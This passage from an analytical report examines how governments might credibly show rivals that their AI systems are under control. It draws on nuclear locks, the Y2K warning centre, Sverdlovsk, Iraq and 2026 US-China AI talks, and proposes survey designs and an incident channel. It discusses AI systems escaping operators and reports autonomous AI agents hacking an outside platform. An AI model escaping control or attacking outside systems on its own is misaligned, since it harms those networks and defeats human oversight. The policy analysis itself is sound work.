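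The players' uncertainty suggests that proving control has a drawback, because a state that has convinced others that its AI obeys will struggle to persuade them later that damage was an accident. Suppose a rival thinks that in any year there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer's AI will escape and damage foreign networks, and a 5 per cent chance that the developer will order such an attack. If damage occurs, the rival will think there is a two in three chance that it was an accident. If evidence of control has already lowered its estimate of an escape to 1 per cent, it will put that chance at only one in six.

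RAND's sessions would be hard to turn into an experiment on this question. RAND ran 52 sessions across nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six per scenario. If it showed evidence of control to half of the groups in one scenario, it would be comparing about three groups with another three, and one persuasive player could decide the result. The players also take the American side, so the games cannot show how officials in Beijing would interpret an American assurance.

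### From the public to leaders, and from intent to control

Leaders differ from survey respondents, so Cebul and colleagues consider whether their findings would apply to leaders. Research on elites suggests that they are more patient than the public and better at anticipating what an opponent will do. An assurance concerns the future, so if it sways ordinary people, who tend to focus on the immediate threat, it should sway leaders too. Results were similar among the respondents who most resembled policymakers. Cebul and colleagues accept that the size of the effects could differ among real elites, but see no reason to expect the direction to change.

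That is a fair defence when the question is whether China keeps its agreements, which an ordinary person can judge about as well as a minister. It is much weaker when the question involves technical evidence. A survey respondent may be impressed by a shutdown drill announced a week ahead, but a minister has specialists who can explain that such a drill proves very little.

Averages can also mislead. A few people would decide whether to sabotage a foreign data centre, so if hawks and doves respond differently to evidence, the average response matters less than which of them is in office. The respondents in these surveys were also Americans, whereas an American project would need to reassure officials in China or Russia.

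Findings about reassurances of intent are even harder to apply to reassurances of control, because a respondent who believes a reassurance of intent has less to fear, while one who believes that a hostile state controls its AI may have more to fear, as in the model of the two fears. *The Price of Peace* therefore does not show that hawks will dismiss evidence of control. A hawk who sees the rival as competent and ruthless may accept the evidence at once, because it fits that view, and become more eager to attack. A hawk who sees the rival as reckless may dismiss the same evidence and go on fearing an accident. Asking people only how hawkish they are would not separate these two groups.

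### An experiment on control

A survey could test the question directly by asking respondents to advise their government about a foreign country with a very powerful AI system. Everyone would read the same description of what the system can do, because those told that it was under control might otherwise imagine a stronger system.

The story would then vary two things independently:

- **Control.** Neutral inspectors run 20 unannounced shutdown drills. In one version every copy of the system stops each time. In another, some copies keep running in six of the drills. A third group reads only the government's statement that its AI is under control.
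- **Hostility.** The country has either respected its agreements with its neighbours or repeatedly broken them to make new demands.

Both versions with drills describe a country that lets inspectors in. If the experiment compared drills with silence, respondents might be reacting to the country's openness rather than to the results. Comparing the successful drills with the bare statement would show what inspection and success together add beyond the statement alone.

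Respondents would first give separate estimates of the chance that the AI escapes, the chance that the government uses it against them, and the harm each event would do. They would then say whether they supported talks, covert sabotage or a military strike. Researchers could also use the separate estimates to check whether the two changes had stayed independent. If people who read about successful drills also rated the government as more peaceful, the researchers would know that evidence of control was working partly by increasing trust in the government.

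In the two-fears model, evidence of control slightly increased the gain from attacking for the rival that mainly feared domination, which saw a 90 per cent chance of hostile use. If that rival saw only a 30 per cent chance, the same evidence would cut the gain from 17.4 to 12.9. The model therefore predicts that successful drills will reduce support for attacking the country with the good record, and leave support for attacking the country with the bad record unchanged or slightly higher. If support fell equally in both cases, people would be treating control as a general sign of good character, and the model would be wrong about them.

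Such a survey would need about 4,700 respondents across six groups. Takei calculated that detecting a small difference between two groups takes about 392 people per group. The main prediction here compares two differences, which takes roughly twice as many people per group for an effect of the same size.

Nobody could recruit that many former ministers and generals, but each official could judge several cases with different combinations of drills and records. Even 100 officials, judging eight cases each, would provide 800 answers. Those would be less informative than answers from 800 separate people, because an official who distrusts inspectors will distrust them in every case. Researchers would ideally recruit officials in both the United States and China, and ask them beforehand whether they expect the other country to be careless or ruthless with AI.

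## Have states convinced rivals that other dangerous technologies were under control?

Governments have tried to reassure rivals about other dangerous technologies, with far more at stake than in a survey. In three well-documented cases, everyone knew the weapons existed, and the question was who or what might set them off: the American locks on nuclear weapons, a joint centre to prevent false missile alarms in 2000, and Pakistan's briefings on its arsenal. In two others, a state denied having forbidden weapons. The Soviet Union lied about an anthrax leak in 1979, and Iraq failed to convince the United States in 2003 that it had disarmed.

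### American locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. By the early 1960s the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe, and records published by the National Security Archive show that American officials wanted the locks to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to Europe until plans for the locks were under way. In June 1962 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* committed the government to buying the locks for every nuclear weapon in the NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces.

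The locks were first meant to stop America's own allies and soldiers from firing a weapon without permission. But a weapon fired that way would probably have hit the Soviet bloc, and Washington also wanted Soviet leaders to know about the locks and fit similar ones. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech at an arms-control conference in Michigan. The Americans shared the idea but kept the engineering secret, and very little about how the locks work is public even now.

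A Soviet analyst who believed McNaughton would have known that some American weapons had locks, but not which ones, or how carefully the Americans handled the codes. In fact, American missile submarines carried no such locks during the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the land-based Minuteman missile, claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the missiles' unlocking codes at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. Moscow could have settled such questions only through the kind of hands-on access that the Joint Verification Experiment later gave both sides at nuclear test sites.

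A formal agreement in 1971 did not close these gaps, because it left each superpower to judge its own performance. Each pledged to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, but only through the measures it "considers necessary", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The Soviet Union signed that agreement and also built its own locks. American encouragement may have had little to do with that decision, because Soviet leaders had their own worries about nuclear control. *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995) describes these worries before and after the crisis. Soviet leaders also had good reason to believe McNaughton without proof, because the United States plainly did not want an ally or a rogue officer to start a nuclear war on its behalf. It would have wanted locks on its own weapons whatever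 Moscow thought.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the locks as a precedent for protecting oneself by making a competitor's technology safer. It observes that contacts between experts can make such cooperation possible later. But it warns that technical help could make Chinese AI more capable, and suggests that incident reporting and risk management may be safer subjects for cooperation.

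The comparison with AI is weakest for theft, because a stolen warhead still has its lock, while a stolen AI model may lack the access controls that ran on the company's servers.

### A joint warning centre for the year 2000

In the late 1990s, engineers feared that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. The Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States said this "Y2K" problem could interfere with the American and Russian systems for detecting launches, and with each military's control of its missiles if false data set off an automated response.

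In January 1995, Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible attack. Norway had given notice of the launch, but Moscow later said the Norwegians had told "the wrong department", The Independent reported.

American missile-warning specialists worried more about Russia's computers than their own. *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center* (Garamone, 1999) reports that in February 1999 Russia accepted an American proposal for a temporary joint centre. The two presidents had agreed five months earlier to a permanent centre in Russia, but it could not be ready in time.

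The Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability opened that December at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American translators, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). The crews watched data from American radars and from satellites that detect the heat of a launch. If Russian screens went dark or wrongly showed an American attack, the Russian officers could tell Moscow over a secure telephone line that it was a false alarm, as Time's *U.S. Missile Specialists Start Worrying About Y2K and the Bomb* explained.

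The Americans wanted to convince Moscow only that no missiles were on their way. The centre provided no evidence about how well either country controlled its own weapons. On that point the public got only assurances. The Washington Times (1999), for example, quoted the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, as saying "we really do not worry" about Russian missiles going off.

The Americans supplied all the centre's data, so the centre was much better at detecting a computer fault than an American lie. Suppose a Russian computer reports an attack, and officers in Moscow think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is real. Their colleagues in Colorado then call to say the American screens are clear. If the screens would be clear in 99 per cent of false alarms and only 1 per cent of real attacks, the chance that the attack is real falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if an American government planning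 a surprise attack would fake a clear screen half the time, the chance falls only to about 5 per cent. Russia could compare the American data with its own radars, but everyone expected those to fail.

Moscow took part even though it had broken off Y2K cooperation in the spring over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, and by December the two governments were quarrelling about the war in Chechnya. The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* reports that nineteen Russian officers spent New Year's Eve beside their American counterparts. No computer fault caused a false alarm that night, so there was no test of whether Moscow would have believed a call from Colorado.

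In June 2000 the two governments agreed to set up a permanent centre where both would share warning data in near real time, but it never opened. Blair, by then an advocate of joint warning, told The Christian Science Monitor (*US and Russia nukes*) that the two countries' systems would perform 20 to 70 per cent better together than either did alone. Both plans responded to the risk of a false alarm, but only the first, which produced a working centre within ten months, had a deadline.

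Satellites can detect the heat of a missile launch, but an AI system that copies itself to a foreign server may produce no signal that another country can see. Officers at a similar centre for AI would depend on whatever each government chose to show them.

### Pakistan's briefings

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that extremists could get hold of a Pakistani nuclear weapon. India was Pakistan's main rival and the United States was officially its partner, but Pakistan feared that the United States might seize or destroy its arsenal to keep the weapons from extremists. That November, the Washington Post reported that Pakistan had begun moving weapons components to secret new locations within two days of the attacks.

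Pakistan wanted the Americans to believe that neither terrorists nor disloyal insiders could take a weapon. General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the arsenal, briefed foreign officials and journalists on the chain of command, staff screening and the guard force. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan’s Nuclear Weapons* lists real reforms, including stronger export-control laws, better personnel security and international cooperation, but adds that instability in the country could undo them. Pakistan kept the locations of the weapons secret and its doctrine for using them deliberately ambiguous, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) notes.

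The United States paid for some of the nuclear security it wanted Pakistan to demonstrate. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan’s Nuclear Stockpile* puts the aid at about $100 million in training and equipment, including intrusion detectors and systems for tracking nuclear material. The equipment reportedly went to Pakistan’s Strategic Plans Division, so the Americans were relying on the organisation whose work they wanted to check. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistan would not let Americans visit the sites to see how it was using the equipment. Pakistani officials also suspected that American locks for the warheads would contain a secret switch for disabling the weapons.

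The Americans responded by publicly expressing confidence that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were secure. In a September 2008 speech quoted in Kerr and Nikitin's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, Admiral Michael Mullen, the most senior American officer, called the weapons secure, but only "to the best of my ability to understand it". His staff could not inspect them.

In private, officials were less sure. In a 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later published, the US ambassador, Anne Patterson, worried that someone working in a government facility could gradually smuggle out enough material for a bomb. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan 101 for American diplomats* reported that another cable gave diplomats prepared answers to awkward questions, including that the United States had no intention of seizing Pakistan's weapons. Each government was therefore offering reassurances that the other could not check.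 Because officials may privately doubt what they publicly endorse, a rival's public statement of confidence is weak evidence that it has been reassured.

Pakistan may have made its nuclear weapons easier to steal by hiding them from the United States. The Atlantic reported in 2011 that Pakistan was moving nuclear components in ordinary-looking vans with little protection, because a guarded convoy would attract American attention. Pakistan dismissed the report as fiction. If the report was true, Pakistan was weakening the control it was trying to demonstrate because it feared that its weapons would be seized.

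There was also some doubt about whose control the briefings described. The Strategic Plans Division is ostensibly an inter-agency body, but the army keeps control of the programme for most purposes, according to the South Asia scholar Christine Fair. An American who accepted everything in Kidwai's briefings would have known that the army controlled the weapons, but not that an elected government did.

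A state that wanted to show its AI was secure would face the same choice about revealing locations. Fences, guards and stock-taking work well for warheads because a thief has to remove a warhead, and a count would show it was missing. But a thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place, so a full inventory would not rule out theft.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. People involved in the Soviet programme said that maintenance staff at Compound 19, a military plant, had failed to replace a vent filter (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*).

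The Soviet government wanted other countries to believe that nothing had escaped and that it had no biological weapons, which a 1972 convention had banned. The convention allowed defensive research, which might have excused a very small leak, but an honest account of the accident would have exposed a weapons factory. Soviet officials therefore blamed contaminated meat. They refused to let foreign investigators visit the city, and the state news agency Tass accused Washington of trying to stir up the arms race.

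The United States had enough information to disbelieve them. After a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported an accident, American analysts reviewed satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and of a visit by the Soviet defence minister. The CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency soon concluded that anthrax had leaked from the plant, and the Reagan administration made Sverdlovsk part of its case that Moscow was breaking the convention.

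But the Americans could not prove it, and the meat story was plausible. Anthrax was common in animals in the region, and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the evidence, and he doubted its sources, which were mostly second-hand. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The same intelligence agencies had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigations in which Meselson took part did not support that accusation.

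In 1988 Soviet scientists presented autopsy data at meetings that Meselson had arranged in the United States, and he called their explanation "completely plausible". That May, the CIA wrote a report subtitled "The Deception Continues". In 1989, ten years after the leak, Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account.

In February 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted to President Bush that the outbreak had started with an accident at a biological weapons installation. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in the region in 1979. Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and returned in 1993. The team saw tissue samples with signs of inhaled anthrax and mapped where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Meselson and colleagues, reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow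 zone running south from the installation. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

American intelligence had been right about the leak but wrong about some details. Because deaths continued for nearly two months, analysts had assumed that later victims caught anthrax from meat. Researchers later rediscovered studies from the 1950s showing that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms.

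Full access to the city let investigators establish a loss of control, but it did not settle whether the Soviet Union had been making banned weapons there. Meselson estimated that less than a gram had escaped, an amount that could have come from defensive research. American experts insisted that pounds had escaped, and a former deputy director of the Soviet programme said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

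Some of the people who repeated the official story may have believed it. Yeltsin said that the KGB and the army had deceived him too. By his account, the head of the KGB got the defence minister to order the plant scrapped, and Yeltsin assumed it had been, but the laboratories moved to another region.

Of the five technologies, anthrax is the most like AI, because a small sample can be grown into a large stock and scientists can modify it. After the accident, the Soviet programme set up a plant in Kazakhstan that produced a strain three times as lethal. But investigators could still trace the outbreak to its source 13 years later from the victims' tissue, their addresses and weather records, whereas an escaped AI would mainly leave computer logs, which its operators, or the AI itself, might be able to delete.

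### Iraq before the 2003 invasion

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Iraq hid much of what it had, then secretly destroyed a large part of it without inspectors or adequate records, so it could not later prove what it had destroyed. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) records that Iraq had no militarily significant stocks of chemical or biological agents when American forces occupied Baghdad in April 2003.

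In a review of its own mistakes, quoted by Time, the CIA concluded that the Iraqi government had at some point decided it could not keep up large-scale deception and adopted a policy of disclosure. But each new disclosure showed that earlier declarations had been false. Inspectors and analysts were used to what the CIA called a "cheat and retreat" pattern and found it hard to accept new claims. The CIA considered this a general weakness of intelligence work, because once analysts know that someone is good at deceiving them, that knowledge heavily influences how they interpret everything else.

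American intelligence had few ways to check. The United States had no embassy in Baghdad, and UN inspectors were absent from the end of 1998 until November 2002. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), American agencies seem to have assessed Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes fairly accurately before 2002 but overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. It suggests that they failed to allow for old stocks decaying and wrongly assumed that production would keep growing.

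When weapons inspectors returned to Iraq, they found no stockpiles of banned weapons. In March 2003, Iraq began destroying dozens of missiles that exceeded the permitted range, even though it faced invasion. President Bush called the destruction part of a campaign of deception.

A state that is sure its rival is a skilled deceiver can explain away nearly any inspection. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent confident that Iraq has hidden weapons, and inspectors then find nothing. If the analyst thinks inspectors would find existing weapons half the time, the analyst's confidence falls to 82 per cent. If the analyst thinks Iraq hides weapons so well that inspectors would find them only one time in ten, it falls only to 89 per cent.

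Saddam Hussein and the Americans misjudged each other badly. He thought the CIA was far better at spying than it was, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*. If he assumed that Washington already knew he had no weapons of mass destruction, he would have seen less need to prove it. He offered better relations through diplomats and journalists, and after his capture he complained that the Americans had refused to listen. But he also had reason to keep Iran unsure of what weapons he had, and it became clear after the war that he had hoped to rebuild his arsenal once Iraq's foreign relations returned to normal. Iraq's claim to have no weapons of mass destruction was true, but any claim of lasting peaceful intent would have been doubtful.

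It is hard to say whether better evidence would have prevented the war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) describes some critics who blame the intelligence agencies for exaggerating Iraq's capabilities, and others who argue that White House pressure led the agencies' leaders to exaggerate. A 1998 law had also made supporting Saddam's removal official US policy. Iraq therefore had little reason to expect that full compliance would satisfy the United States, an extreme case of Pauly's assurance dilemma.

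Iraq's failure has little bearing on how to demonstrate control, because nobody in Washington feared that Iraqi weapons would escape from the government by accident. It is more relevant to a state that claims to have shut down or deleted a dangerous AI, though that state would have a harder task than Iraq did. Inspectors can dig up the remains of a destroyed shell and test the soil, but they cannot tell from an erased hard drive whether there was another copy.

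### Shared danger, information and willingness to believe

| Case | What the rival needed to know | Shared danger | What the rival could find out for itself | Willingness to be persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear locks | Whether anyone could fire a weapon without permission | High | Almost nothing about the locks | Fairly high, since the claim suited American interests |
| Year 2000 centre | Whether an attack was under way | High, with a fixed date | Its own radars, which might fail | High for a few weeks |
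| Pakistan's briefings | Whether extremists or insiders could take a weapon | High | Some intelligence, but no access to weapons | High in public, lower in private |
| Sverdlovsk | Whether anthrax had leaked, and whether the Soviet Union was making weapons | Low, since the victims were Soviet | Satellite images, intercepts and émigrés, but no access to the city | Low in Washington, higher among some scientists |
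| Iraq | Whether forbidden weapons still existed | Low | Little until inspectors returned in late 2002 | Very low |

No rival in these cases independently confirmed that another state's controls worked. The Soviet Union knew almost nothing about the American locks, yet it seems to have accepted them more readily than the United States accepted anything from Iraq, even though inspectors were visiting Iraqi sites. Shared danger appears to have mattered more than the quality of the evidence, but five cases cannot prove that, particularly as each involved different governments and weapons.

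The danger of being wrong may explain much of the difference in willingness to believe. If McNaughton's claim had been false, Moscow would still have had its own missiles to deter an American attack, so it risked little by believing him. In 2003, American leaders told themselves that wrongly believing Iraq could lead to a chemical or nuclear attack. A rival that expects AI to neutralize its nuclear deterrent is closer to the American position in 2003, so it would demand much better evidence than the Soviet Union got about the locks.

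The cases also differ in whether the state could admit to having the technology. The United States, Russia and Pakistan could discuss their safeguards because they openly possessed nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could not report a faulty filter without exposing a banned weapons programme. An international ban on some kinds of AI would create the same difficulty, because a state that had secretly built such a system would have to admit breaking the ban in order to warn others that the system had escaped. Governments could reduce the penalty for building a banned system if the state promptly reported its escape. That would make early warnings more likely, but it would also weaken the deterrent against breaking the ban.

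## What assurances about AI control have governments given each other?

Since 2022 several governments have promised to keep people in control of AI, mostly by promising not to hand certain decisions to machines. A government could keep such a promise by having a person approve every use of a nuclear weapon, even if an AI system at a commercial laboratory escaped its operators. These promises therefore give rivals little evidence about whether a country's AI systems can be controlled.

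### Nuclear and military promises, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. Because the promise covers "informing" decisions, it appears to rule out letting an AI system judge alone whether radar data show an attack, as well as letting one launch a missile. The three governments offered no way to check the promise. An outsider would have to examine their early-warning software and launch procedures, which are among their best-guarded secrets.

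The US government's Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, published in February 2023 and revised that November, addresses control more directly. Endorsing states promise to test military AI rigorously throughout its life, and to be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The first version repeated the nuclear promise, but the revised one left it out. The declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspections. Endorsing states also promise to release "appropriate" information about what they have done, but each decides what is appropriate, much as the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents let each superpower judge its own safeguards. More than fifty states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

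China made a narrower promise in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise covers only that decision, so either country could let an AI system analyse warning data and give a general a false alarm without breaking it, as long as a person gave the order. Again, nobody could check whether the promise was kept, but it was fairly easy to believe because neither leader would want a machine to start a nuclear war. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 talks, calls it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

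The two governments had also held talks on AI in Geneva that May. The Americans called them "candid and constructive" and the Chinese "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Both the channel and the State Department post whose holder had helped lead the American side ended with the change of administration in Washington. More than two years after the talks, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that there had been no official dialogue since.

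### From the Beijing summit to an incident channel

The release of the AI model Mythos changed Washington's attitude. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm about the model in both capitals prompted quiet discussions before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A senior American official said the White House wanted a channel for communicating about AI, like those the two countries already had in other fields. On 14 May, during the summit, Bessent described a different aim. According to Lawder, he said the delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models.

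China's foreign ministry announced five days later that the two presidents had agreed to government talks on AI. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The short report mentions neither the protocol nor non-state actors.

In June, Trump signed a memorandum ordering American national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The memorandum addresses controllability more directly than the diplomatic texts do. But it is an instruction to American officials, who must also adopt AI faster, and it gives Beijing no assurance about models that private companies are still training.

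On 20 September, Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. He then told reporters that the AI dialogue had begun and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that Bessent did not explain how the system would work. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" and described them as part of trade consultations.

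Xi visited Washington three days later, and both governments then announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical but differ on the dialogue's name and the timing of its next meeting. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", while China called it an "AI Dialogue" that would do so "in November 2026". The full Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), also says that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

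Trump dislikes the term "AI" and has proposed "super intelligence" instead, so the White House seems to use the new term for the technology in general, not only for systems that surpass humans. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording (Zhao, 2026, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Answers a Question on Artificial Intelligence*, in Chinese). The choice of word may not matter much, but Beijing described something closer to politeness than the agreement Washington had announced. Their accounts differed in a similar way in November, on a more serious subject.

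### What happened in Shenzhen?

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington expected from the dialogue. He said the two countries would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and would have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted the dialogue to protect both countries from common dangers and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen was supposed to advance this work.

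Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Bessent counted this among the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

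The Chinese account contains no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view and does not mention military decisions. The two leaders may have agreed on more than Xinhua reported, or Bessent may have described a friendly conversation as a commitment. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement, on "minimum guardrails", but that phrase does not appear in Xinhua's account either.

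Even Bessent's version leaves much unsettled. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It is unclear what makes a military action "major", or whether a person who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute counts as involved.

It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue held its planned November session. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks mentions it. Both governments had publicised the September talks within a day, so their silence is weak evidence that senior officials did not hold a similar meeting. Lower-ranking officials could still have met privately. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

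### What the incident channel leaves open

The incident channel is the part of the 2026 agreements most relevant to loss of control. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly when one of its own models causes serious trouble, but public statements do not define a serious incident or specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

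A recent incident shows how hard it would be to set a threshold for alerts. In July, 700 OpenAI agents acting autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The United States could have treated this as a crime against a company and no concern of China's, or as the kind of event the channel is for, because a large group of AI agents had attacked an outside organisation. A low threshold would produce so many alerts that officials might stop reading them carefully, while a high one might delay the first alert until the damage was already spreading.

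It is also unclear which models count as a country's own. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so an American firm could download one, modify it and lose control of it on a server in Texas. The Chinese government would probably not know this had happened, and the US government might not consider the model American.

Staffing matters because the two governments have a poor record of reaching each other. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The 2024 talks involved diplomats and White House security staff, while the September talks were led by Bessent and He, economic officials whose staff would not normally be the first to hear of a malfunctioning AI system. A company probably would be, and the Singapore-based researcher Manoj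 Harjani told Lim and Kok that the private sector was missing from the plan. A government cannot pass on a warning until it receives one, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion.

The governments must also decide what the recipient of an alert may do. The recipient might ask questions, offer help, disconnect its networks or demand that the other side shut the system down. If it might also attack the data centre, few officials would want to send the alert. An agreement that an alert does not justify retaliation would make honest warnings more likely, but a government whose hospitals had just lost power might not honour it.

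### How a rival might read a warning

Chinese experts have stressed the danger of misreading an accident. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that agreed contacts, incident categories and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Sun said such a system depends on shared vulnerability and does not require prior trust. A text from Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security, warns that a rival could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

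An invented example shows how much a warning could help. In the earlier discussion of war games, a rival whose networks had suffered damage put the chance of an accident at two in three, and the chance of a deliberate attack at one in three. Suppose that the developer's government can now use an incident channel, and that a government ordering an attack would send a false warning as cover 10 per cent of the time. The rival's new estimate depends on how often real accidents lead to a prompt warning:

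| Share of accidents followed by a prompt warning | Chance of an accident, given a warning | Chance of an accident, given no warning |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 47% |
| 30% | 86% | 61% |
| 10% | 67% | 67% |

If an incident channel works well, a warning is strong evidence of an accident. But silence then looks more suspicious than it did before the channel existed, because an innocent government would probably have called. A government that agrees to a channel could therefore be accused of an attack if its own companies are late in telling it about an accident. If companies are so slow that only one accident in ten leads to a prompt warning, the rival learns nothing from a warning or from silence.

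A channel that worked would also tempt attackers to send false warnings. If they did so half the time, even the best channel in the table would raise the rival's estimate only from 67 to 71 per cent. Each side could reduce this danger by including details the other can check on its own networks, such as the addresses an escaped system is using.

A warning sent before any damage is harder to interpret. An American official who reports that a powerful model may have copied itself abroad is admitting a failure, which makes the report somewhat credible, but is also revealing that the model exists and can do this. A Chinese official who mainly fears domination might pay more attention to the model's capability than to the failure, or suspect a threat. If the two sides had already exchanged several routine alerts about minor faults, the message would be easier to recognise as a warning.

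### Cheap talk, disclosure or costly signal?

None of the steps so far is clearly a costly signal of control:

| Step | What another state could check | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French nuclear promise, 2022 | Nothing | Cheap talk |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Only what endorsing states choose to publish | Cheap talk, with a weak promise of disclosure |
| Biden and Xi on nuclear use, 2024 | Nothing | Cheap talk |
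| Agreement to hold talks, May 2026 | Whether the talks take place | Cheap talk about control |
| US memorandum on fielded systems, June 2026 | That the order exists, but hardly whether agencies obey it | Mostly cheap talk to a foreign reader |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Whether the other side answers and sends alerts | Cheap talk until someone uses the channel |
| Plan to exchange testing practices, November 2026 | The methods, if the exchange happens | Promised disclosure of methods, but not of results |
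| Reported understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Nothing | Cheap talk |

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* would treat some of these differently, because it counts policy statements as tied hands. But a promise ties a government's hands only if others would notice a breach. If an American or Chinese agency secretly let an AI system filter nuclear warnings, other governments would probably never find out, so a promise not to do this constrains a government very little. A broken promise to attend a meeting is easier to notice but matters much less.

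The incident channel could become more informative than the other items on the list. Opening the channel is easy, and a government with badly controlled AI has at least as much reason to want it as a government with well-controlled AI. Sending an honest alert is harder, because it reveals a failure to a rival. A record of such alerts, including some that the rival could compare with its own observations, would be useful evidence.

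Exchanging testing methods would help each side interpret the other's published results, though it would give neither side evidence that the other's systems are under control. A Chinese expert who understood an American test, for example, could better judge how often an uncontrolled system would pass it. Bessent specified testing before release, which would not cover the period when a company uses a powerful model only internally.

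None of these texts contains a claim that a particular powerful system is under control. Xi says that AI *should* remain under human control, and Bessent says that the two sides *expect* to discuss how to keep it there. Any government could easily make such statements, even if it privately doubted that its engineers could control its systems.

### Signals pointing the other way

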